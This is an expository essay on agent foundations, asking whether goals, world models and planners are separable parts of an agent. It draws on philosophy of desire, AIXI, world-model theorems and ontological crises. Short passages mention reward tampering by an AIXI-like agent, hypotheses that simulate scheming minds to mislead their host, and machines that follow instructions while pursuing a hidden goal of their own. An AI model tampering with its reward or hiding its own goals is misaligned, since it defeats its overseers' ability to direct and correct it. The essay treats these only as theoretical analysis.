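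If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to tell which of the two motives she had, even though both can lead to the same action. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Similarly, anyone who can read the three-action agent's planner can see whether it looks for the largest number or the smallest.

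This works only if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might track something else, which is part of the problem of what a goal's words refer to. The problem is harder with human brains because they have no variable names.

### Desire as a role

Many philosophers of mind think that a mental state is a desire because of the role it plays in producing action. Robert Stalnaker gave a well-known version of this view in *Inquiry* (1984), and Graham Oddie discusses it in a paper covered by the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018). On this view, a person desires something if they tend to do whatever would help produce it if their beliefs were true. Someone who walks to a shop that closed last week still wants what it sold, because the walk would have helped them get it if the shop had been open.

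Stalnaker's definition refers to beliefs, so it can handle a case that measuring control in bits could not. When we swap two rows of the three-action agent's world model, the agent takes action 3 because, according to its model, that action usually leads to the pond. If the model were correct, the agent would get there 80% of the time. By Stalnaker's definition, it still desires the pond but is mistaken about how to reach it. The agent with the reversed planner and the original table desires to be anywhere but the pond. Since the definition concerns what the agent is disposed to do, an agent that maximises R has the same desires as one that minimises −R.

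Stalnaker's definition takes the agent's beliefs as given, so it can't settle what Alice wants until we know whether she expects to win. It also seems to count too many things as desires. Oddie imagines a demon that puts a chip in a man's brain, so that he turns on any radio within reach that he believes he can turn on. The definition seems to imply, oddly, that he wants those radios to be on. One difference is that a man who wanted radios to be on would look for more of them, while the chip makes him use his beliefs only about radios he can already reach.

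According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theories of desire define desires by dispositions to act. The entry gives a similar objection to these theories from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault may become disposed to serve that way, even though she doesn't want to double fault.

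Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this objection by defining a desire by its function. On their view, a desire has the function of bringing about its own satisfaction, even when it fails to do so. The tennis player's belief has no such function, so it isn't a desire to double fault.

The two approaches can disagree about the reversed agent. Suppose its programmer meant to write a planner that maximised but typed the wrong symbol. The agent desires to avoid the pond if we go by its dispositions, but one could say, going by function, that the table is still meant to get the agent to the pond and the planner is broken. A specifier can learn from the function what the programmer was trying to build, but should use the agent's dispositions to predict where it will end up.

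Some philosophers do not tie desire to action. Galen Strawson argues that a creature with no disposition to act could still have desires if it was disposed to feel pleasure and displeasure. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with using representations to drive a kind of learning from reward. These accounts may be better theories of desire, but a creature that felt or learned without ever affecting anything would have no ultimate effects for its desires to determine.

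### The desire box

Jerry Fodor thinks that people store their thoughts as sentences in an inner code. The same sentence, "there is an orchard here", could be something a person believes or something the person wants. Fodor and Stephen Schiffer describe the sentence as being in the person's "belief box" in the first case and in the "desire box" in the second. The boxes are metaphors for how the rest of the mind uses a sentence. A sentence is in the desire box when it is used so that, together with the person's beliefs, it tends to produce actions that would make it true.

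In the three-action agent, the numbers 1, 0, 0 can be a utility table in which only the pond has value, or a row in the world model for an action that always leads to the pond. Whether they are a goal or a prediction depends on where the planner uses them in its calculation.

Benson-Tilsen writes that a goal element must have a supporting structure, because otherwise it is "just an inscription on a box" labeled "utility function". This box is an actual container, which the other parts of the mind may never read. For Schiffer and Fodor, by contrast, being in the desire box means being read, so anything in it affects what the person tends to do.

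### A network with no separate beliefs

Talk of boxes suggests that each desire is a separate item that one could add or remove on its own. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that certain neural networks contain no such items. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes their argument as the most widely debated of those that use such networks to conclude that beliefs and desires do not exist.

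Ramsey and colleagues begin with how we ordinarily explain what people do. Suppose a woman goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would have been enough to make her go. We assume that there is a fact about which desire moved her. She might have gone because she wanted to see her assistant, while her wish to send e-mails played no part. Ramsey and colleagues call the assumption behind this *propositional modularity*. It holds that beliefs and desires are separate states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause something on one occasion and stay inactive on another.

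They then trained a small network to tell whether sentences such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs" were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 73 adjustable numbers, counting connection strengths and biases. After training on 16 sentences, the network's output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not among the 16.

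Ramsey and colleagues found no part of this network that stood for "dogs have fur". Each answer depended on many connections, which also contributed to many other answers. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence. In a traditional model of memory, which has a separate entry for each fact, one could point to the added entry.

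They conclude that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them, but they don't argue that it does. Their example concerns beliefs, and they say only briefly that the argument extends to desires. The networks classify sentences and never act, so they aren't direct evidence of what happens to a goal. Still, if an agent stored its goals this way, a specifier who wanted to replace "pond" with "orchard" would have no single entry to change.

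Critics have suggested that the separate items are there but hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where the sentence would be hard to find, yet someone who understood the system could delete it and leave the rest alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their networks might contain a hidden code of this kind and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics must show that such a code is likely.

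One candidate is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units, which differs for each sentence. But a pattern exists only while the network is processing its sentence, and people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it.

A better candidate is the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern, which lasts even when the network is idle. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these dispositions are too interconnected to act separately. In their example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is not running, and either fact could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. Ordinarily we would say that he used one fact, the other, or both. In the network, the same connections support both dispositions, so it makes no sense to ask which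 of them produced the conclusion.

The dissertation *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism (1993)* argues that the mind is a network of this general kind and that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires can also be right. Stalnaker's definition shows one way both could be true. It requires only that a person be disposed to act in certain ways and does not mention separate internal parts, so a network that controlled a body could satisfy it.

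The problem with this reply is that if desires are only dispositions of the whole system, there may be no answer to which desire took the woman to her office. Someone can predict what she will do without that answer, but a specifier who wants to remove one of her desires and leave the other alone needs a part to change. A mind might therefore have desires in Stalnaker's sense without having a goal element.

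### The encrypted utility function

tsvibt raises a case in which the goal is a separate item but outsiders can't read it. Suppose an agent's utility function is encrypted. Outside observers can't tell from it how the world will end up, and they can't write a new goal unless they learn how the agent will decode it. He asks whether the encrypted function is a goal element at all, and leaves the question open.

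Suppose the pond is number 0, the orchard 1 and the car park 2, and the three-action agent stores one of these numbers instead of a utility table. It also has a secret key, which is 0, 1 or 2. To find its goal, the agent subtracts the key from the stored number, adds 3 if the result is negative, and gives utility 1 to the place with that number. If the stored number is 2, the goal is the car park when the key is 0, the orchard when the key is 1, and the pond when the key is 2. If someone picked the key at random, an outsider who sees only the stored 2 learns nothing about where the agent is trying to go.

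The stored number is as much a part of the agent's goal as the utility table was, because the agent decodes it and acts on it, and a different number would make the agent go somewhere else. The number is also small, but it isn't wieldy for an outsider, who can be certain that changing it will change the goal but not know which goal they are choosing. Its causal specificity is about 0.69 bits for someone who knows the key, the same as for the original table, and zero for someone who regards all three keys as equally likely.

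So whether the encrypted function is a goal element depends on what we need the term for. If a goal element is whatever specifies the mind's ultimate effects, the function qualifies, provided that we count the key as part of the supporting structure. If a goal element also has to be something that a specifier can use, the function qualifies only for specifiers who have the key. Benson-Tilsen's original requirement that the element be wieldy was always relative to a specifier in this way. The element can still be at least partly knowable to someone without the key, who can tell from the agent's design that the decoded number will control what the agent does, just as one can trust a theorem prover without knowing what it will prove.

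The division between the goal and what reads it is less clear in this agent. Changing the key redirects the agent just as changing the stored number does, so one could equally call the key the goal and the stored number part of the machinery. The reversed planner is a simpler case of the same problem. It has, in effect, a key with two settings, maximise and minimise, and a specifier who doesn't know the setting can't tell whether writing 1 for the pond will attract the agent or repel it.

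An agent's goal might also be encrypted with a key the agent lacks. Suppose its designers programmed it to decrypt the goal first and then pursue it. Until the agent decrypted the goal, it would behave the same way whatever the goal was, but the goal could still determine its ultimate effects. If the agent never decrypted it, the goal would have no effect, like a file that no program reads.

A stored item is a goal only if the agent contains a mechanism that decodes it as one and acts on the result. It isn't enough that some possible key would decode it that way. With a suitable key, the text of any novel decodes to "orchard", just as any reward function produces any behaviour with a suitable planner.

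## The world model and search that turn a goal into action

A planner that reads its goal correctly still needs informative predictions. Suppose the three-action agent has the pond as its goal, but all nine probabilities in its world model are one third. Every action then has an expected utility of 1/3, so the agent has to break the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered action. It would take the same action if we moved the 1 in its utility table to the orchard or the car park. The goal's causal specificity has therefore dropped from 0.69 bits to zero, even though the planner still reads the goal.

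The actions tie whenever the model's three rows are the same, whatever their figures. Suppose every row held the average of the three true rows. The model would then accurately describe how things turn out when somebody picks actions at random, but the agent would again have no basis for choosing an action by its goal, because the model would not show what difference each action makes.

A model can also have the right differences attached to the wrong actions. If we swap the predictions for actions 1 and 2, the agent that wants the pond takes action 2, which leads to the pond 20% of the time and the orchard 70% of the time. With the orchard as its goal, it takes action 1 and reaches the orchard 10% of the time. The goal's specificity is still 0.69 bits, because each goal still leads to a different action. A specifier could learn by trial and error to write "orchard" to get the pond, but someone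 who took the table's entries literally would be wrong about where the agent was going.

Many errors in the model do no harm. If it gave the three actions a 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 chance of reaching the pond, instead of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05, the agent would still take action 1, because for a goal of this kind only the ranking of the actions matters. The model needs to be more accurate when the actions' expected utilities are close. When the car park was worth 0.95 to the agent and the pond 1, action 3 beat action 1 by only 0.01. If the model put action 3's chance of the car park at 0.88 instead of 0.9, and its chance of the orchard at 0.07 instead of 0.05, action 3 would score 0.886 against 0.895 for action 1. The agent would then switch to action 1, but would lose only 0.01 in expected utility.

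The search can fail even when the model is right. A planner that evaluated only actions 1 and 2 would find that each has a 0.1 chance of reaching the car park. The agent would then get there one time in ten, even though its model shows that action 3 would succeed nine times in ten. Checking all three actions is easy, but twenty moves with three choices at each make about 3.5 billion possible plans. A planner with limited time has to leave most of them out, so it may miss the plan that would best achieve the goal.

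### How much of the machinery a specifier has to understand

The supporting structure can leave out most of the model's contents. As tsvibt argues, if we know that the agent learns by a sound process, we often don't need to know what it has learned.

His example is an agent with a Bayesian world model. It starts with a wide range of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities according to how well each hypothesis predicts what the agent observes. Suppose the three-action agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for the true table and 0.5 for the one with rows 1 and 2 swapped. It takes action 1 and arrives at the pond. The chance of that was 0.8 under the true table and 0.2 under the swapped one, so the probability of the true table rises to 0.8. If the agent takes action 1 again and arrives at the pond again, it rises to 0.94.

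If the first trip ends in the orchard instead, the probability of the true table falls to 0.125 and the agent tries action 2. That action usually leads to the orchard, which is unlikely under the swapped table, so one trip that ends there brings the probability back to one half. Over many trips the evidence favours the true table. A specifier who knows that the agent learns this way, and that the true table is among its hypotheses, can predict without seeing any of the agent's observations that it will settle on action 1. We trust the theorem prover for a similar reason.

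tsvibt limits the claim to things that "emanate evidence", and makes an exception for "possession by manifested hypothetical demons". The phrase seems to refer to a worry about very general sets of hypotheses. Some of the hypotheses might be programs that simulate scheming minds, which could predict well until the agent relied on them and then mislead it.

A more ordinary problem is that the agent may explore too little to discover its mistakes. An agent that is confident that action 1 reaches the pond only 10% of the time will take action 2. It will then find the pond one time in five, as it predicted, and never try action 1, which would show its mistake. So a specifier who relies on the agent's learning has to know both that it explores enough and that it draws the right conclusions from what it sees.

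A decision rule converts a goal into a choice, but tsvibt argues that it isn't enough on its own, because without a world model it can't translate a statement of the goal into effects. The agent with nine equal probabilities, for example, has a faultless decision rule. Causal decision theory and its rivals differ in how they calculate what an action would bring about, but none of them supplies the facts needed for the calculation.

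### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI combines a sound learner with a complete search. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W,

where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that outputs o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when it receives the actions a₁ … aₘ.

Here k is the current step and m is the last one. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a numerical reward r.

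W is the world model. Each program q is a complete hypothesis about the environment, since it takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and shorter programs get more weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 13-bit program has one eighth of that. AIXI learns by dropping from the sum every program that would have produced different observations and rewards from those it has already seen.

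The alternating max and Σ are the search. Each Σ averages over what the agent might observe next, and each max picks the best action given the observations so far. AIXI therefore plans how to respond to what it observes rather than committing to a fixed list of moves.

A two-move example shows why this helps. Suppose the three-action agent wants to visit both the pond and the orchard, and the same nine probabilities apply to each move. If it fixes both moves in advance, its best plan is to take actions 1 and 2 in either order, which succeeds with probability 0.58. If it can choose its second move after seeing where the first one led, its probability of success is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it starts with action 1, and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.70 if it starts with action 2. It should therefore start with action 2, because when that action misses the orchard, it often reaches the pond,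 which the agent also needs to visit.

Nobody can run AIXI, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish producing their output. It is useful here because each part of its formula has a clear role. W and the search are the same whatever the agent's goal is, so the place to look for a goal is the bracketed sum, rₖ + … + rₘ.

The bracket in AIXI's formula only adds up rewards, which arrive with the observations. What we would call AIXI's goal therefore lies partly in how the environment produces those rewards. An agent following the formula would seek the reward signal by any means available, including tampering with its source.

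Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, U(a₁o₁ … aₘoₘ), which the agent applies to its whole history of actions and observations. A specifier can then edit the goal without changing the environment. The paper also describes an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and weights each candidate by its probability given the history. If the three-action agent gave a probability of 0.7 to a utility function that values only the pond and 0.3 to one that values only the orchard, action 1 would score 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 and action 2 would score 0.35. Anyone who wanted to redirect this agent permanently would have to change the rule that assigns the probabilities, because the agent can revise the probabilities as it learns.

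Dewey's utility functions still apply to what the agent does and observes. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard had the agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the states of that model. An entry for "pond" can then refer to a pond in the modelled world instead of a picture from a camera. But the designers write the utility function before the agent learns the model, so they must describe the pond in a way that will match some structure in whatever model it learns. Hibbard accepted that this relies on assumptions about the environment and won't work in every possible one.

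### General intelligence as the ability to take any goal

A utility-based version of AIXI would accept any computable utility function and pursue it with the same machinery. Some people think general intelligence is this ability to steer the world towards any given goal. They compare a system that has it to a general-purpose computer, which can run any program. Manufacturers used to design separate circuits for separate products and now put programmable chips in nearly all of them. On this view, AI will similarly converge on one design that takes the goal as input.

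Some agents can be better than others at goals in general, despite a common objection based on the "no free lunch" theorems. These theorems show that no search method beats blind search when averaged over every function it might have to optimise. But they apply to a search that starts with no information about the function and has to sample its values, whereas an agent that can read its goal starts with more information. Averaged over the pond, the orchard and the car park, the three-action agent succeeds 80% of the time, while an agent that acts at random succeeds a third of the time.

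The objection is stronger when the goals are very detailed. Most conceivable goals specify something like the position of every atom, and nobody can bring those about, so a genius and a random process do equally badly. The claim therefore has to be limited to goals that the agent's actions could make a real difference to. It also has to include some standard of success, because an agent that acts at random forever will eventually reach any state it can reach from wherever it is, and in that sense achieves every such goal.

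A further difficulty for a specifier is that a machine could take any goal as input and still have a goal of its own, which might be why it follows instructions at all. Similarly, a builder can plant an orchard for one client on Monday and dig a pond for another on Tuesday, taking both jobs to earn money for something else. He accepts a wide range of goals, but his clients' instructions don't specify his ultimate effects.

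### What a competent agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) precisely defined an agent that accepts many goals so that they could prove whether such an agent needs a world model. Rodney Brooks had suggested in 1991 that it does not, reasoning that the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it.

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Each action, taken in a given state, has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state.

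The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of n of these is a goal of depth n, and a goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a failure rate of at most δ, up to depth n, if for every goal of that depth or less

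P(success of this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success of the best possible agent).

The theorem places no conditions on how the agent works inside or how anyone trained it. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each of the world's probabilities P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, where the bound is widest, it gives these maximum errors:

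| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| n = 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| n = 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Knowing a probability to within 0.71 is uninformative, because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. But an agent that achieves goals of depth 1,001 only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still reveals each probability to within 0.07. Long sequences leave so little room for error that even a modest rate of success requires good knowledge of the world.

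Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Let the three-action agent keep acting, with the same nine probabilities wherever it stands. To find out how likely action 1 is to lead from the car park to the pond, we give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

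- start with action 1, and then, in ten tries of action 1 from the car park, reach the pond at most k times;
- start with action 2, and then, in ten tries of action 1 from the car park, reach the pond more than k times.

Its first move commits it to one of them. When k is 7, reaching the pond more than seven times has a probability of 0.68, so the best possible agent starts with action 2. When k is 8, reaching it at most eight times has a probability of 0.62, so the agent starts with action 1. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8, which is correct. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could only switch when k is 8 or 9, which would give an estimate of 0.8 or 0.9.

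Richens and colleagues also tried the method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Using goals of depth up to 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the method seems to work even on agents that are good only on average. But these agents had explicit world models and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but gives no independent evidence that agents without one would acquire it.

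*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a plain policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy has enough information to reconstruct the world's probabilities, and this is what "contain" means in their paper's title. They say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has a table of predictions inside it, like the one in the three-action agent.

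### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound gives no information when n is 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step, its choices may reveal none of the world's probabilities.

The original three-action agent is in this position. If its goal is always to reach one particular place in one move, we could replace its model and its planner with the list "pond: action 1; orchard: action 2; car park: action 3", and it would behave exactly as before. Goals such as "the pond or the car park" would need a few more entries. An observer can infer from the list that action 1 is at least as likely as the others to lead to the pond. But this would also be true if every action led there with probability 0.01 or 0.99, so the observer can't put limits on any single probability.

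Graded utilities give somewhat more information about the model. The agent switches from action 1 to action 3 at a car-park utility of 0.9375, which is a ratio of differences between probabilities in the model, (0.8 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.1). This ratio still doesn't give the probabilities themselves.

The list doesn't help the agent visit both the pond and the orchard in two moves. If action 1 led to the orchard 20% of the time and never to the car park, the best action for each single place would be the same as before. But starting with action 1 would now succeed 72% of the time, against 70% for action 2, so the agent should change its first move. To handle such goals, the agent needs something closer to the actual probabilities.

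A goal doesn't always need a world model to have effects. If the specifier has only a few one-step goals in mind, the supporting structure can be a list. As the goals require more steps and become more varied, the list has to grow until it contains as much information as a model would.

### Random choices, hidden states and averages

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent may choose at random, its failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chooses between two bets by tossing a coin wins at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5, fifty tries and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error rises from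 0.07 to about 0.12.

Cifuentes also showed that simpler bets are enough. If a transition has probability P, one can offer the agent a choice between achieving it r times in a row, which has probability Pʳ, and missing it s times in a row, which has probability (1 − P)ˢ. Action 2 leads to the pond with probability 0.2. An agent that knows this prefers trying for seven misses in a row (0.21) to trying for one hit, but prefers trying for one hit to trying for eight misses in a row (0.17). Those two choices alone show that P is between 0.188 and 0.203.

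The result for hidden states applies even to worlds in which every place looks the same. This is surprising, because an agent in such a world can have a model of it without ever knowing where it is. Cifuentes explains that the bets have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required tries. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it decides which bet is more likely to succeed, and it may then win without noticing. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of to the actual places, it could be optimal in a uniform-looking world while knowing nothing about it. A time limit might also make the theorem false.

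Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement that the agent do well at every goal with a requirement that it do well on average over a given set of tests. He also proved that agents that can observe only part of their environment need memory. Suppose that two rooms look the same, and action 1 leads to the pond 80% of the time from one and 20% from the other. An agent is equally likely to be in either room and has to bet on whether action 1 will lead to the pond. If it doesn't remember how it got there, it wins half its bets, whatever it does. An agent that remembers wins 80%, so an agent that forgets loses 37.5% of the achievable success rate. Any agent that wins more than half its bets must have kept some record that distinguishes the rooms.

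Nayebi stresses that the results depend on the tests. An agent doesn't need to distinguish situations if none of its tasks depends on the difference. When the tests fall into separate groups, he shows that the agent's memory has to preserve the distinctions that each group requires, which he calls informational modularity. This result concerns which information the memory preserves. It doesn't prove that capable agents have separate parts, because an agent could store all the information mixed together. He also shows that when the world switches between regimes in which the same bet has opposite outcomes, the agent has to keep track of the current regime. He likens this record to a mood or an emotion, although it represents how the world will respond rather than what the agent wants.

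### Causes and regulators

An agent can predict its world correctly without knowing what causes what. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that face changes in their environment rather than new goals. They proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of these changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

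Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, in a world whose state includes a barometer reading and the weather, an agent that knows how each action changes the two together can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. Its plans would go wrong only if someone jammed the barometer's needle.

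Both results have a famous predecessor, a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by how low the outcome's entropy is. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that such a regulator must respond to each state of the system in one definite way. Conant and Ashby count this as a model, even if the response is the same in every state.

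An agent can count as a model of its surroundings by Conant and Ashby's standard without observing anything. In the three-action example, action 3 has the most predictable outcome, so an agent that always takes it is the best regulator available and therefore meets the standard.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth repaired the theorem by having the regulator store a summary of its data about the system before it receives an objective. It must then act on the summary and the objective. If, for any two different beliefs about the system, at least one possible objective would call for different actions, the summary has to preserve everything the data imply about the system. The regulator could ignore the orchards if its objective were always to find the pond, but not if it might have to find anything.

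Wentworth's version gives an agent a reason to store its knowledge in a form that doesn't depend on its current goal. This is half of the separation built into the classical agent. But the result depends on assuming that the agent is given its objective from outside, after it has finished learning.

### The agent structure problem

None of these theorems shows that an agent that behaves as if it had a goal, a model and a planner really has those parts. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Researchers now call this the agent structure problem, and it is still open. The obvious counterexample is a giant table that lists an action for every history and goal. Such a table would be impractically large, since by Cifuentes's count the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A theorem that excluded oversized agents might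 avoid this counterexample, but nobody has yet proved one that shows an agent must have all three parts.

*Agent*, a web page explaining what a research group means by the word, lists the parts that such a theorem would have to derive: a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism for choosing actions based on the values and the model. The page gives an informal argument for some of them. A system that reliably improves the world by its own standards, in many different environments, has to find out which environment it is in, because an action that helps in one can do harm in another. It therefore needs channels and some kind of model. The page includes the representation of values without deriving it. It also allows that the parts may not be sharply separated.

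The theorems on world models don't fill this gap, because they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues define an agent as a rule that takes a history and a goal as inputs, and Nayebi and Cifuentes use the same kind of definition. An observer also has to know the agent's goal to infer its model from its actions. Someone who sees the three-action agent take action 2 can't tell whether it wants the orchard and has a correct model, or wants the pond and has a model with the first two rows swapped. Richens and colleagues' method could distinguish these agents only because the experimenter sets the goal each time.

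The theorems don't cover an agent with a single lifelong goal, and such an agent may have neither a full model nor a separate goal. Consider an agent that keeps one number for each action, the fraction of times that the action has led to the pond. After enough experience its numbers are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05, and it takes the action with the highest number. If the world changes, the numbers change and the agent adapts, so judging by its behaviour, it clearly wants the pond. But each number is both a prediction and a preference. The agent has no record of orchards and no utility table that someone could edit to send it to one. To redirect it, a specifier would have to change what its learning rule counts and then wait for it to learn three new numbers. If it had stopped learning, they would have to supply the new numbers themselves.

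## How a goal refers to things in the world

The planner in the three-action agent doesn't use the headings "pond", "orchard" and "car park". It matches probabilities with utilities by column. If someone swaps the headings "pond" and "orchard" in both tables but leaves the numbers where they are, the agent behaves as before. But a specifier who wants the pond and writes 1 under "pond" now puts the 1 in the second column, so the agent takes action 2 and usually ends up in the orchard.

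The first column refers to the pond because its probabilities match how often each action really leads there. A specifier who wants to choose an outcome has to know which column refers to which place. Matching columns to places is a small case of the faithful translation that tsvibt called a "big if". With three columns, the specifier can find the translation by trying each one. An agent that learned its own model might have millions of unlabeled states, some of which match nothing in human language, and it might replace them all when it learned something new.

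### When the model changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its utility function assigns no number to the situations it now considers possible. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

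His method applies to models with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a certain probability, and each state produces observations with a certain probability. It looks for a mapping φ that matches each new state with one or more old ones, with weights that add up to 1. The new state's utility is then the weighted average of the old ones:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s) · U_old(t), summed over all old states t.

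De Blanc wants the structure of the two models, not the names of their states, to determine φ. So he also looks for a mapping in the other direction and checks how well each model can stand in for the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and matching states should produce similar observations. De Blanc's program adds up the differences between the predictions and adjusts both mappings to make the total as small as it can.

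He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five. The best mapping that the program found has these weights:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
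| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fifth square inherits a utility of 1 and the others inherit 0, so the agent walks to the right end. De Blanc thinks it intuitively should do this. He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one square short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

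The right answer is less obvious if the agent's goal was the third of the four squares, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor these are different squares, and nothing in the old utility function favours either. The mapping gives the fourth square a utility of 1 and the third 0.496, so the agent would stand one step from the right end, even if the person who put it there wanted it two steps from the left door.

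### How the mapping affects the goal

Suppose the three-action agent learns that there is no single pond. Its new model contains a pool that holds water all year and a hollow that floods in winter. The pool matches the old "pond" with a weight of 0.9, and the hollow with a weight of 0.4. The remaining weight for each goes to the orchard and the car park. Since the pond was worth 1 and the orchard and car park are worth 0, the pool has a utility of 0.9 and the hollow has a utility of 0.4.

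If one action reaches the pool 40% of the time and otherwise leads somewhere worthless, its expected utility is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. An action that always leads to the hollow has an expected utility of 0.4, so the agent goes there. If the hollow had matched the pond with a weight of 0.3 instead, the agent would have tried for the pool, even though its old utility table and its beliefs about what each action does would have been the same.

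In de Blanc's method, the weight of 0.4 reflects how similarly the hollow and the old pond behave in the agent's models. That similarity may have little to do with why the specifier wanted a pond. A specifier who wanted it for fish would give the hollow 0 because it dries out, while one who wanted it for frogs might rank the hollow above the pool because fish eat tadpoles.

The averaging rule is a choice too. It makes a place somewhat like a pond worth as much as a 40% chance of a real pond. Another rule could give each new state the utility of its closest match. The pool would then be worth 1 and the hollow, which is more like the orchard, would be worth 0, so the agent would try for the pool.

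The result can even depend on chance, because De Blanc's program starts from random weights and improves them step by step. In the corridor, it found several mappings that no small change would improve, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. Two agents with the same models and the same old goal could stop at different mappings and end up with different new goals. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

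tsvibt suggests another way out of the crisis. The agent could look back at its past behaviour, ask what goal would explain it in light of its new understanding, and adopt that goal. But as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, many goals fit the same behaviour. If the agent used to go to the pool, it might have wanted that pool, or any open water, or a quiet place without cars.

He originally treated this way of resolving the crisis as part of the goal-making process, but in a later edit he counts a preference about how to resolve such ambiguities as part of the goal element. The pool and the hollow show why, since changing the rule that produced the weights can redirect the agent just as changing the old table can. He adds that such preferences may draw on the whole mind, in which case the idea of a separate goal element "is just confused".

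### Two kinds of water

In an online discussion of whether AI systems will have a goal slot, two people considered an agent that sets out to make lots of watery-looking stuff. It then learns that oxygen can form a watery-looking liquid with either ordinary hydrogen (light water) or deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen (heavy water). One part of the agent might come to care about light water and another about heavy water, so that each keeps undoing the other's work. The agent might instead think it over and decide that it really likes heavy water. Or it might put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light water.

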